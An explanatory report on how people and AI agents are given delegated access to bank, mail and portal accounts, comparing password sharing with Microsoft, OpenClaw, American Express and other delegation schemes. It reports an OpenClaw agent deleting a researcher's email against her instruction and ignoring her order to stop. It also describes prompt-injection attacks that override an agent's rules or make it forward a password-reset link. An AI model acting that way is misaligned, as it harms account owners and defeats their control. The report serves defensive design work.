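The corrected estimates are higher than the raw counts because the program missed many more accounts than it wrongly flagged. At Rady, for example, suppose guardians had used 64 of every 100 accounts. The program would have caught about 52 of them and wrongly flagged about one of the other 36. That adds up to 53, the number it actually flagged.

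Many of the misses had simple causes. For example, if a mother wrote Sue but the hospital's records said Susannah, the program didn't recognize her daughter's name. Liang, Vedak and colleagues later tested an AI model on the same task in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (2024).

The estimates cover only accounts that had sent a message, which excludes 62% of the teenagers' accounts at the three hospitals. The method can't detect a parent who reads test results but never writes. An account counted even if a guardian had written from it only once in almost six years, so the figures don't show that guardians were the main users.

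This sharing may discourage teenagers from writing about sensitive subjects, because they know a parent can read the account. In the samples that the doctors read at Rady and Stanford, Ip and colleagues found that accounts guardians had used were less likely to contain a teenager's message about a sensitive subject such as pregnancy or mental health. But those accounts may also have contained fewer messages from teenagers on any subject, and the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory.

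### Why helpers don't use a separate login

**Many people don't know about delegation.** This reason has the best evidence. In the 2025 survey by Gleason and colleagues, only 43% of patients knew that they could register a helper. Phoenix Insights' *Power of Attorney* (2025), a British report, similarly found that most people know little or nothing about powers of attorney. Knowing isn't always enough. About a third of the patients who knew they could register a helper had done so, although many of the others may not have needed help. In *Users' perspectives on a demonstration to increase shared access*, Dukhanin, Wolff and colleagues (2025) identified both low awareness and low motivation as barriers, based on interviews with clinic staff and survey comments from patients and helpers.

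Staff sometimes lead people to share passwords. The 2022 review by Gleason and colleagues describes a study in which 45% of hospital personnel endorsed patients sharing their login with a helper. Only 7% of personnel in that study didn't know that helpers could have a separate login, so most of those who endorsed sharing must have known about it. Ip and colleagues suspect that some parents never chose to impersonate their child, because staff gave them the teenager's login by mistake when they signed up, but their study didn't test this.

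**Setting up delegation takes too long.** The Which? survey showed that British banks can be slow to register a power of attorney. One woman who answered the *Hidden Heroes* survey had managed her father's money for 11 months after his stroke. She described a long effort to set up a lasting power of attorney, then difficulty getting his bank to process it. Patient portals require less, but Gleason and colleagues think that registration can still deter a helper who isn't a patient at the same hospital group. None of these studies tested whether a faster process would reduce password sharing.

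Some people share passwords because they need access before formal delegation can be set up. Helpers often start after a sudden event, such as a stroke or the death of the spouse who used to handle the money. If a father's heating company threatens to cut him off on Friday, a password that works tonight is more useful than a form that takes two weeks. The evidence for this reason comes from individual accounts, and no survey in this report counted how many helpers began with a password because they were in a hurry.

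**The official arrangement doesn't fit.** Which? found that some British banks refuse online access to attorneys, so an attorney who wants to pay a bill online may have to use the owner's login. That could explain why people with a lasting power of attorney use passwords more often. Devon Fields Consulting interprets the result this way, and several attorneys in its survey asked for access through the banking app. But attorneys may also use passwords more often because they help people who are more seriously ill and need more done for them. Other helpers wanted much less authority than a power of attorney gives, such as permission only to view the account.

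**The owner doesn't want to make it official.** A father may be happy for his neighbour to pay his bills but reluctant to name her as his representative. The same could be true of couples, and 26% of the British helpers had helped a partner or spouse. A wife who has always done the household banking may never have thought of herself as a delegate. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Foong and colleagues didn't include it among the reasons their participants could choose.

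They instead asked helpers why the owner needed help. Helpers mainly answered that he was unfamiliar with the technology, saw the task as too difficult or found the app hard to use. They chose each reason more often than physical or cognitive limitations. The answers don't directly explain password sharing, but they point to a problem with delegation, which the owner usually has to set up himself in the same app he can't manage. Sharing a password is easier because he can just write it on a card.

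### Would a better login change people's habits?

Havens's 2024 master's thesis, *Designing Behavioural Nudges to Encourage Financial Propriety of Older Adult Proxies*, blames password sharing on the lack of better ways to give a delegate access to a bank account. *Proxy Accounts & Behavioural Nudges* describes a prototype that Havens and Latulipe built to fill that gap. The prototype gives the helper her own login and limits what she can see. All 21 people who tried it liked it, and many asked how to sign up, according to Fitzhugh's *Password sharing is common for older adults*, an article by the researchers. However, hospitals already offer this kind of login for patient portals, and few patients register anyone for it.

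The clinics in the 2025 study tried to change that with a year-long campaign. Staff handed out brochures, raised the subject during visits and helped patients to register someone. Among patients without a registered helper, 0.7% gained one in the six months before the campaign, 1.3% during its 12 months and 0.6% in the six months afterwards, so the monthly rate stayed about the same. The only clear improvement was that registered helpers used the portal more, though Gleason and colleagues call the result a modest success. The campaign may not have reached many people. Only 7% of survey respondents remembered receiving written material about the separate login, and 8% remembered talking to staff about it.

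The clinic with the highest registration also enforced its rules. When someone else wrote from a patient's account, staff warned that they would deactivate the account if it happened again. This may have persuaded helpers to register, but the clinic specialized in geriatric medicine, so more of its patients probably needed a helper. Dukhanin and colleagues suggest making registration the default, so that patients would have to opt out.

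### What this suggests about AI agents

None of these researchers observed people delegating to software, so their findings are only indirect evidence about AI agents. The findings suggest that many account owners would keep sharing passwords with agents, as some bank customers already do, even if their bank offered agents a separate login. Owners would probably be least likely to use the separate login if they had to find the setting themselves or wait for approval, while sharing a password would let the agent start work at once.

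The company that supplies an agent could make delegating to it easier than delegating to a neighbour. The company designs how the owner connects his accounts, so it could send him straight to the bank's approval page instead of asking for his password. That would help only if the bank had such a page for agents. If a supplier asked every new customer for a password, it would spread impersonation much faster than families do.

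An agent impersonating someone might also be harder to detect from its writing. The program at the children's hospitals relied on parents forgetting to write as their child. An agent that the father has told to write in his name may make that mistake less often, so a hospital would need other signs that he wasn't the author.

The studies can't show whether people would trust an agent as they trust a relative. The father may give his neighbour the password because he has known her for 30 years, and he might refuse it to a company he has never heard of. People who use agents may also have different reasons for wanting help. Many of the account owners surveyed found the technology too difficult, whereas someone who sets up an agent to save time may be able to use a delegation menu but not want to spend ten minutes on it.

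## Where have AI agents already been given delegated access?

A few services now treat an AI agent as separate from its owner. Employers can give an agent its own work account and let it send mail on a manager's behalf. American Express has published a design for agents that shop within limits a cardholder has approved, though nobody was using it in October 2026. Some financial companies let agents view accounts but not move money, or plan to. None of these arrangements would let the father's agent, acting under its own name, pay his electricity bill from his bank account.

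### Agents with their own work accounts

Microsoft lets an organization create a user account for an AI agent in Entra, its system for managing workplace logins. Microsoft's *Agent 365 Identity* describes an account much like an employee's. The agent can have a mailbox and file storage, send email and set up meetings. It appears in the organization chart, and colleagues can mention it by name in a chat or document. The organization has to buy a licence for the agent, as it would for a person.

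The agent's account has no password or passkey. Microsoft links it permanently to one parent, the agent's underlying identity in Entra, and the agent can sign in only with a token that Entra has issued to that parent. Microsoft also exempts the account from the second check that people often face at sign-in, such as a code sent to a phone. The account's security therefore depends on how well the parent's credentials are protected.

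Microsoft's technical guide describes the parent as impersonating the account. Both identities belong to the same agent and neither belongs to a person, so this differs from the neighbour's impersonation with the father's card.

An administrator can end the agent's access by deleting its account. Deleting the parent also deletes the account. An organization can also name a human sponsor for an agent, and Microsoft offers a way to transfer the role automatically when the sponsor leaves or changes jobs. This partly follows the old email standard's advice to name a person responsible for any program that sends mail.

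The account's permissions are similar to a guest's, although it can look up more of the organization's users and groups. Microsoft says nobody can give it a privileged administrator role, but testers at Compass Security found that some powerful roles, including Exchange Administrator, were still available to agents.

### Agents that borrow a person's permissions

An agent with its own account is at first more like a new colleague than a delegate, because it can read only what other people have shared with it. It becomes a delegate if, for example, an executive gives it access to her mailbox.

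An agent can work with the permissions of a signed-in user, an arrangement Microsoft calls "delegated access". Suppose an executive asks an agent to find the lease she received last March. The agent receives a token that represents her, exchanges it for one that the mail service accepts, and searches her mail. It can open anything she can, but only while handling her request.

Microsoft says the agent acts "as if the user is performing" the task, which sounds like impersonation. It counts as delegation in the stricter sense if the mail service can see both the agent's identity and the user's. Microsoft says the method provides strong auditing when the agent has its own identity.

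The two methods carry different risks. An agent that borrows the executive's permissions gets all of them, including access to files she has forgotten about, but loses them when the task ends. An agent with its own account may start with no access, but Microsoft describes this kind of access as persistent and accumulative, so the agent may be able to read a great deal a year later.

### What an agent might reveal to colleagues

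The main risk Microsoft names for agents with their own accounts comes from the information they accumulate. Any colleague can upload a file or forward an email to the agent, which may later use it to answer someone else. Anyone who can talk to the agent might get a reply based on everything it can read.

For example, a personnel manager might forward a list of planned redundancies to an agent and ask it to draft the letters. Later, a salesman asks the same agent who will be on his team in the spring. He isn't allowed to open the list, but the agent is, and its answer could reveal the redundancies by leaving out the two colleagues who are about to lose their jobs. A human assistant could make the same mistake, but she would probably realize the list was secret.

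Microsoft lets employers apply the sensitivity labels and barriers between departments that they use for staff to AI agents as well. For its own Sales Development Agent, Microsoft also filters out unrelated information, such as other customers' deals, before it reaches the AI model. But Microsoft doesn't control what an outside company's agent does with material the agent has already read. It provides the labels and expects the agent to follow them, and the employer's IT staff can block an agent that doesn't support the required controls. Microsoft advises beginners to start with material they could share publicly.

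### What Microsoft has released

Microsoft has released Entra Agent ID, its system for identifying agents, but may not have fully released agent accounts with mailboxes. Entra Agent ID became generally available in April 2026, according to a copy of Microsoft's release note in Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026). Agent 365, a product for managing an organization's agents, followed on May 1, as itelio's *Microsoft Agent 365 becomes generally available (GA)* reported.

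However, the May release covered only agents that act on behalf of a licensed user, according to 365 Community's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ*. Agents with their own mailboxes stayed in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, and Microsoft extended the trial licences to December 2026. It isn't clear whether these agents have since left the programme. Scout, a Microsoft assistant with its own Entra identity, might be one of them. Microsoft was aiming for a general release of Scout in October, according to UC Today's *Microsoft Scout and the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365*.

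In November, Microsoft said that Agent 365 contained more than 50 million agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). That total doesn't show how many have their own accounts, and most may act with the permissions of whoever is using them.

### OpenClaw's delegate

OpenClaw is open-source software for running an AI agent that can use a person's email, calendar and messaging apps. In its simplest mode, the agent uses the owner's credentials and its replies appear to come from the owner. OpenClaw's *Delegate architecture* describes a second mode for organizations, modelled on an executive assistant. In this mode, the agent has its own email address and calendar, and works for one or more people under permissions the organization sets.

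The guide divides those permissions into three tiers, and advises starting with the lowest:

1. **Read and draft.** The agent reads mail, calendars and shared files, and writes drafts. A person has to send them.
2. **Send on behalf.** The agent sends mail and creates calendar events under its own identity. Recipients see its name "on behalf of" the owner's.
3. **Act on a schedule.** The agent carries out standing instructions without asking each time, such as sorting the inbox every morning. People check its work afterwards.

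For the second tier, an administrator creates an ordinary Microsoft 365 user account for the agent and gives it Exchange's Send on Behalf permission, which a human assistant can also have. To let the agent read mail, the administrator registers a separate application and restricts it to the agent's mailbox and the owner's. Without that restriction, the application could read everyone's mail.

Google's version is looser. The administrator gives OpenClaw's software a permission called domain-wide delegation. The administrator can limit this permission to certain actions, such as reading mail, but it applies to every user in the organization. The software is supposed to sign in only as the agent's own user, but whether it does depends on its setup.

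### Which of OpenClaw's limits can the agent break?

OpenClaw's safeguards operate in three places, and they aren't equally strong:

| Example of a limit | Who or what enforces it | If a malicious email tells the agent to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail but don't send any | The mail provider | The provider refuses to send the message |
| Don't use a web browser | OpenClaw's gateway, the program that runs the agent's tools | The gateway blocks the browser |
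| Don't email outsiders without a person's approval | A text file of instructions that the agent reads | The message goes out if the agent obeys the email |

OpenClaw calls the rules in the text file "hard blocks" and the last line of defence. One forbids the agent to carry out commands it finds in incoming messages, but prompt injection can override it like any other rule in the file.

Exchange's Send on Behalf permission doesn't enforce the rule about outsiders. It covers mail to anyone, so Exchange will deliver a message to a stranger whether or not a person has approved it. Exchange also can't distinguish the second tier from the third, because both use the same permission. An organization that wants its mail provider to guarantee human approval has to stay on the first tier, where the agent has no permission to send.

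The gateway is stronger than the text file because it blocks a tool even if the agent decides to use it. But the organization runs the gateway itself and has to configure it well. OpenClaw's sample settings turn off the tools for editing files but still let the agent run commands on the computer, which can also change files. OpenClaw recommends isolating the agent from the rest of the computer when security matters.

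The guide also advises setting up logs before the agent handles real data. Exchange's audit log can record what the agent's account did, while OpenClaw keeps transcripts of the agent's sessions. The transcripts could help explain why the agent sent a message, which the audit log wouldn't show.

This design suits an office with an administrator. The father doesn't have one. If his daughter installed OpenClaw in its simplest mode, the agent would again use his password.

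### A payment credential for one purchase

An American Express cardholder can't add an AI agent as an authorized user. In April 2026 the company announced a separate route for agents, a set of tools for developers that includes a service called Intent Intelligence. On October 13 it published a detailed framework for the service. Suppose the father asks an agent to buy a particular kettle from a particular shop for no more than $60 by Friday. The framework has four stages, as The Paypers describes them:

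1. The system records the instruction and its limits. The father confirms his identity and approves them.
2. The system creates an identifying number for the instruction and a token that summarizes its limits.
3. The agent's software uses the token to obtain a payment credential. The agent pays with this instead of the father's card number, and the limits he approved also apply to the credential.
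4. The number and token stay with the purchase, so that American Express can check it against what the father approved and consult them again if there is a dispute.

American Express engineers write in *Building Trust in AI-Powered Transactions with Amex Agentic Commerce Experiences* (2026) that the company checks that the instruction is still valid and that the purchase meets its conditions before issuing the credential. The authorizations expire quickly and are protected against reuse.

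These limits can be much narrower than a $200 cap on a human user's card. The cardholder can set a maximum price, an expiry date and preferred merchants, according to etailment's *American Express* (2026). The cardholder can also make a purchase conditional, for example by letting the agent buy travel insurance only if it has booked the flights.

Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026) reports an example from American Express in which a customer asks an agent for white Nike trainers in size 9. If the agent sends the order to Adidas by mistake, the system blocks the purchase. This mistake is fairly easy to catch because the order goes to the wrong merchant. Nike trainers in the wrong size would be harder to spot without a list of the items.

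American Express plans to solve this with Cart Context, a service that would let merchants share what is in the basket. After the April launch, American Express' *The next generation of commerce* still listed the service as under development. An American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that sharing the basket is optional for merchants.

Purchases are even harder to check against vague instructions. Laurence Booth, who runs the payments company Trust Payments, points out in ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) that "the best" option is much more subjective than a specific product at a specific price. If the father had asked for a good kettle, American Express could still enforce the $60 limit, but it couldn't easily check whether the kettle was good.

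Intent Intelligence wasn't live in October 2026, and American Express confirmed that no company had yet connected a working service to it. The system for registering agents, which the design depends on to keep unknown agents out, was also unfinished after the April launch. American Express's promise to protect customers from some errors by registered agents hadn't taken effect either.

Agents had already bought things with American Express cards by other means. American Express said in its April announcement that it had completed AI-assisted transactions with partners. There can't have been many, since Luke Gebb, the executive in charge of the project, told Fortune (2026) that there had probably been as many press releases about agents shopping as actual transactions.

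### Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard have their own versions, called Intelligent Commerce and Agent Pay. Visa's developer guide, *Intelligent Commerce*, describes a system that also keeps the customer's card number from the agent, by replacing it with a token. The system checks that the real customer is involved by having them approve the token's use with a passkey, such as a fingerprint on their own phone.

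American Express says its framework differs from its competitors' mainly in timing, because the issuer learns what the customer has approved before the agent tries to buy anything. All three companies are still developing their systems, and the difference may not last, since American Express published its framework partly so that others could adopt it.

### Looking at accounts without moving money

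Some financial companies are more willing to let an agent see an account than to let it make payments. The US brokerage Charles Schwab is developing a connection that would let outside AI tools retrieve balances and do research, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. The connection would use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems.

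MCP doesn't by itself make a connection read-only, so Schwab would have to refuse any request to move money, as a bank would for a human helper with read-only access. Citigroup already offers something similar. It bars outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts but allows limited read-only access through approved open banking providers, companies that retrieve financial data through a controlled connection. This is closer to the bills app with an access token than to naming a delegate, because Citigroup approves the provider but may not know that an AI agent is reading the data.

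AI companies have also begun to offer read-only tools. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google's Gemini can analyse spending and track payments through Google Wallet, and that Anthropic launched a similar tool in November 2026. TechRadar gives few details, and the tools' usefulness depends on which accounts they cover. For instance, if Gemini could see only payments made through Google Wallet, it wouldn't have detected the $1,800 transfer to the roofing firm.

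Schwab blocks Meta's assistant, Muse, as an unauthorized agent, and no bank or brokerage seems to have announced an approved connection for it.

Even with a read-only connection, prompt injection could expose the father's private information, particularly if the same agent could send email from his account.

### How the cases compare

The table applies the five questions to each case. The last column combines Schwab's planned connection with Citigroup's existing one.

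| | Microsoft agent account | OpenClaw delegate | American Express Intent Intelligence | Read-only financial connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in late 2026** | Mailboxes in preview as of May | Available | Published, but not live in October | Schwab's planned, Citigroup's available |
| **Who may be a delegate?** | An agent registered in Entra | An agent with its own account in the organization | An agent registered with American Express | Outside AI tools at Schwab, approved data providers at Citigroup |
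| **What may the delegate do?** | Use whatever people share with it | Read, send on behalf or act on a schedule | Make purchases within limits the cardholder approved | See information but not move money |
| **What does the service record?** | Actions under the agent's own identity | Actions by the agent's account, with transcripts kept by OpenClaw | What the cardholder approved, when and through which agent | Not described in the press reports |
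| **How does access end?** | An administrator deletes the account or its parent | An administrator removes the permissions | The approval expires, or American Express cuts off the agent | Not described in the press reports |
| **Who bears a loss?** | Not specified in the guides | Not specified in the guide | American Express in some cases, once its promised protection begins | Not settled for leaked information |

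## Which limits on human delegates would work for agents?

OpenClaw's setup guide gives an agent the same Exchange permission to send mail that a human assistant would get, and American Express plans spending limits for agents as well as for authorized users. Some limits on people also work well for software, but others work mainly because the person is slow, sensible or afraid of getting caught.

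A limit on a human delegate should work for an agent too if the service would still refuse after repeated attempts to break it, at any hour of the day. The father's bank rejected the $1,800 roofing payment regardless of who had ordered it. But the father also has protections that nobody wrote down. The neighbour pays a few bills a month, so he has time to notice a mistake before she repeats it. She can see that his roof is sound. If she stole from him, she could lose a friend and face prosecution. An agent works much faster and has no money or reputation of its own to lose, and its judgment can fail in ways that hers wouldn't.

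### How speed changes a payment limit

Suppose the bank limits each payment to $50 but doesn't limit the total. A helper who makes three payments a day could spend at most $150 a day. An agent that makes one payment a minute could spend up to $72,000 a day over 1,440 payments.

| Limit | Helper making three payments a day | Agent making one payment a minute |
|---|---|---|
| $50 per payment | $150 a day | $72,000 a day |
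| $200 in total per month | $200 a month | $200 a month |

These are the largest possible amounts, assuming the account has enough money and the bank's fraud checks don't block any payments. With both limits in place, the helper could reach $200 on the second day, and the agent could reach it with its fourth payment. The father would have less time to notice the agent's mistake, but he would lose no more than with the helper.

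An aggregate cap therefore works however fast an agent acts. So does a prepaid balance, like those behind some carer cards, if it doesn't refill automatically. The father might also want to cap free actions, such as how many messages an agent can send or delete in a day, though few people would set that limit for a neighbour.

### Two requests at once

A spending cap can fail if the bank approves two payments at the same moment. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment-checking system designed by the writers' company, ChainIT. In its example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month with approved suppliers. When the agent has $5,000 left for the month, two requests for $4,000 each arrive simultaneously. If the system checked both before recording either, it would find enough left for each and pay out $8,000.

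ChainIT's design prevents this by counting a request before approving it:

1. The system takes one request first and reserves $4,000 for it.
2. It now has $1,000 left to allocate, so it refuses the other request.
3. It issues a credential that can make only the first payment, and only once.

If a payment needs a person's approval, the system reserves the money before asking, so that no other request can use it while the person decides.

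A neighbour with one card can normally use it at only one till at a time, but an agent can send several requests at once or divide a job among other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on agents' permissions, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and asks two other agents to buy it. Each of them keeps to its own limit of one, but the owner ends up with two items.

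Retries can cause the same problem. Suppose the father's agent orders a $94 payment to the electricity company and the connection fails before the bank replies, so the agent doesn't know whether the bank paid. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the amount reserved until the outcome is clear, and giving the payment an identifier that stays the same if the agent tries again, so the bank can recognize the repeat. But an AI agent might respond to the failure by ordering two payments of $47, which don't look like the original. The cap would still limit the damage if the bank had kept the first $94 reserved.

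ChainIT has a commercial interest in this design, and its paper reports no test results. But reserving part of a shared limit is an established technique in other computer systems, so a bank wouldn't need ChainIT's product to do it.

### Named payees and end dates

A list of approved payees works well for an agent because the bank can check every payment against the list. It also makes errors of judgment less costly. If the agent pays the electricity company twice, the father will probably have a credit on his next bill, whereas he may never recover money sent to a criminal.

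The list has to include each company's account number as well as its name, because a common fraud is to pose as a supplier and send new bank details. A careful helper might phone the supplier to check. In ChainIT's design, a person's approval of a payment becomes invalid if the account number changes afterward. A new payee also needs approval from someone with the authority to make that payment, and the approval doesn't widen what the agent can do next time. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that a criminal could still deceive the person who approves the payment.

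The service can enforce an end date for an agent as easily as for a person, but the right length may differ. HMRC's 90-day limit suits a friend who helps with an occasional tax question, but an agent acting once a minute could take 129,600 actions in that time.

*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype website with much shorter sessions. The user gives each agent a high, medium or low level of trust, which lets it work for two hours, one hour or five minutes after it first uses its access. Each level also has a final deadline, ranging from six hours to a day. The website refuses requests for data that the user hasn't allowed the agent to see.

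The father wouldn't want to renew his agent's access every two hours to pay a monthly bill. He could instead grant it access for several months, with the bank allowing only short sessions during that time. Someone who stole the credential for one session could then use it only briefly.

### Why reading mail is riskier for an agent

A bank can enforce read-only access against an agent just as it can against a person. Letting an agent read mail is riskier than letting a person read it, because a message can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent (prompt injection). A human delegate would probably ask the account holder before following strange instructions in a message, but an agent might carry them out.

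Suppose an attacker asks the electricity company to reset the father's password, then emails him instructions for the agent to forward the company's latest email. An agent with the same access as a Gmail delegate can read both messages and forward the reset link. The mail provider would see nothing wrong, because the father has allowed the agent to read and send mail.

*OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) described agents as being as naive as people. An agent can still be riskier than a human helper, because an attacker can send the same message to thousands of people who use the same agent, and the agent could act on it before anyone looks at the inbox. The article covers a single case, which doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, so the father can't use it to put a percentage on his own risk.

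*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) recommends fixed rules outside the AI model to limit what an agent can do, because instructions alone can't reliably stop prompt injection. Zhou and Zhang suggest separating information that an agent can use from permission to do something new. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner. A trusted directory can supply the address of Alice, the partner's contact, but a request in a document to copy in Bob can't give the agent permission to do so. Similarly, the father's agent could learn from an electricity company's email that he owes $94, but no email should be able to add a payee.

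Read-only access to mail is safer if the agent has no way to pass on what it reads. Removing its permission to send mail might not be enough, because an agent with a web browser could submit that information through an online form. The father would have to consider everything the agent can do, not just its permissions in his inbox.

### Drafting without sending

In OpenClaw's lowest tier, an agent writes drafts and a person sends them. The mail provider enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, but it does depend on the person's. The daughter will probably read the drafts if she receives three a week, but she may start sending them unread if she receives sixty a day.

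Blackburn and colleagues similarly argue that requiring a person to confirm every payment would make delegation pointless, and they reserve approval for requests outside the agent's normal limits. For the father, drafting makes most sense for letters and emails, because there are few of them and a mail provider can't easily judge whether their contents are right. A bank can check a regular bill against a list of payees and a cap without involving him.

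### An agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI systems behave as intended, said that an OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox against her instructions. The same method had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent started deleting anyway. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down.

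Yue blamed a process called compaction. An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, including the conversation and any emails it has read. When that space fills, the software replaces older text with a shorter version. Yue's real inbox was much larger than her test inbox, and she said her instruction disappeared during compaction. She wasn't certain this was the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one.

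The accounts differ on how much she lost. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the agent told Yue it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds" of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them. All three rely on what Yue posted online. People can often recover archived or recently deleted mail, so she may have permanently lost less than the headlines suggest.

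A human assistant wouldn't normally forget such an instruction halfway through the job, and would take much longer to delete hundreds of emails by hand. Yue's limit therefore depended on the delegate remembering it and working slowly. Afterwards, the agent added a rule to its memory file requiring approval before it acted. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explained that text in this file survives compaction. That makes the rule harder to lose, but the mail provider still doesn't enforce it.

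Yue wanted the agent to suggest what to delete, so it needed permission to read mail but not to delete it. Neither Gmail delegation nor Exchange's Full Access separates reading from deleting. As a middle option, a provider could let an agent move up to 20 messages a day to the bin but not empty it. That would be enough for routine tidying, and mistakes would be easy to reverse.

### A power of attorney for software

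Akram's *Power of Attorney Model* proposes basing agents' authority on the power of attorney that people already use. The post, which Akram drafted with an AI system, describes an agent that was supposed to have read-only access to the workplace messaging service Slack but posted in a channel, and the people there banned Akram.

Under the proposal, an agent would act under its own identity, and its owner would list what it may do in a record that services could check. The owner could revoke this authority at any time, and the agent could pass part of it to another agent only with the owner's permission. Akram describes the power of attorney as a metaphor to guide the design rather than a technical standard ready for use.

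Ibrahim and Li's more formal version treats delegation as a contract whose conditions a computer can check. An employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is inside the company's network, or let it edit proposals but not budgets. An agent that passes on some of its authority must give the next agent a narrower grant. They prefer this to relying on access tokens alone, because a token's contents stay the same after the service issues it, even if circumstances change.

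The main objection is that a power of attorney can be very broad because the law expects a human to use judgment. The father can let his daughter handle all his banking without predicting every bill, because her legal duties to him guide what she does. If he gave an agent the same authority, the bank couldn't tell from the wording whether he wanted the agent to sell his shares. The agent would have to decide that itself, and a malicious email could influence its decision.

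A narrow grant may not cover an emergency plumber when a pipe bursts. The father could solve this by giving his daughter the broad power of attorney and the agent a short list of routine tasks. The agent would ask her about anything else.

The legal rule that some powers need express wording is a good model for that list, but the bank needs categories it can recognize. It can't tell whether a transfer is a gift, but it can recognize a transfer to a new payee, a card order, or a change of address. It could refuse all three unless the father had specifically allowed them.

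A ban on passing authority to others is harder to enforce. ChainIT's design ties each credential to a secret cryptographic key, so a program that copies the credential can't use it without the key. But the agent could still carry out that program's requests itself. Zhou and Zhang describe credentials that an agent can pass on only with the same limits or tighter ones. If every program's spending also counts toward the same cap, breaking the ban can't increase the father's maximum loss.

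### What current systems can enforce

Zhou and Zhang's survey shows that researchers have built ways to enforce many of these limits. Some systems check each action and its details before carrying it out. Others keep passwords with an intermediary, so the agent can request an action but never holds the login. A third group tracks where information came from and can prevent text in an untrusted email from determining who receives a message. Many of these are research systems rather than features of ordinary bank or email accounts.

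The systems all depend on an accurate description of what an action does. If a tool for summarizing bills started sending them to an outside company, a check based on its old description could miss the change.

A limit can also get lost between two services. Suppose a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly but then issues a credential that says only "send mail". The mail service would find the credential valid and deliver the summary to Bob. Zhou and Zhang express the requirement mathematically, and in simplified form it is:

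*what the controls allow ⊆ what the owner approved*

The symbol ⊆ means everything on the left must also be on the right. A message to Bob is on the left but not on the right, so the system fails the test even though nobody forged a credential.

This makes payments easier for the father to delegate than email. A bank already has the payee and amount when it decides whether to make a payment, whereas Exchange's Send on Behalf permission lets a delegate send mail to anyone.

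Zhou and Zhang also recommend comparing different ways to do a task before granting access. For the father's bills, this is a reason to send the agent copies rather than give it access to his whole inbox.

### A grant for the father's agent

The grant below covers regular electricity, water and phone bills. No bank described in this report offers all of its terms, and the terms covering email need support from his mail provider.

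| What the grant says | Who enforces it | Why the father needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signs in under its own name. | The bank | The bank can apply these limits to the agent without restricting him. |
| It receives copies of emails from the three companies in its own mailbox. | The father's mail provider | It can't read messages from his bank or the heart clinic. |
| It can write only to him and his daughter, who send any replies to the companies. | The agent's mail provider | It can't forward his mail to a stranger. |
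| It can't delete anything in his mailbox. | The father's mail provider | It can only delete its own copies. |
| It can see payments from his account to the three companies. | The bank | It can check whether he has already paid. |
| It can pay only those companies, at account numbers he has approved. | The bank | A false email can't redirect the money. |
| It can pay up to $120 at a time and $200 in a calendar month. The bank reserves each amount before approving it. | The bank | The total stays the same however fast it works. |
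| A new payee or larger amount needs approval from him, or from his daughter under her power of attorney. The approval covers one payment. | The bank | One exception doesn't become a permanent permission. |
| The bank refuses everything else, including new cards, loans and changes of address. | The bank | He doesn't have to think of every possible misuse. |
| The agent can't pass its access to other software. | The bank, in part | If it does so anyway, the same cap applies. |
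| The grant ends after 90 days unless he renews it. | The bank and both mail providers | He doesn't have to remember to end it. |

Without extra approvals, the agent could spend at most $800 before the grant ended, because 90 days can span four calendar months. All of it would go to companies the father already uses.

He should have the companies' password-reset links sent to a different address, so the agent doesn't receive copies. He or his daughter also needs to look at the bills occasionally. If the electricity company mistakenly charges $110 instead of $94, the payment is still within every limit, and the bank will make it. The neighbour might have noticed the extra $16 and phoned the company.

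## How should an agent's actions be recorded and its access revoked?

Even if the bank enforces every limit in that grant, the father may be unable to see what his agent did or stop it quickly. He needs an audit log that shows the agent acting for him and what it relied on. He also needs revocation to cover payments the agent has scheduled and any other software it has brought in. Few organizations had even such a log in 2026. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

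### A token that names both the owner and the agent

An email sent "on behalf of" someone shows the recipient two names. An access token can give a service the same information. The token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues provides two fields for this: "sub", short for subject, holds the person whose account it is, and "act", short for actor, holds whoever is using the token. If the bank issued one to the father's agent, its main part might look like this:

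```
{
  "sub": "father@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "bills-agent@example.com" },
  "scope": "pay-listed-companies",
  "exp": 1796126400
}
```

The last line is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. It works out to noon, Greenwich time, on December 1, 2026. A token for impersonation has no "act" line:

```
{
  "sub": "father@example.com",
  "scope": "pay-listed-companies",
  "exp": 1796126400
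}
```

Both tokens allow the same payments and expire at the same time, but a bank that receives the second can log only the father's name.

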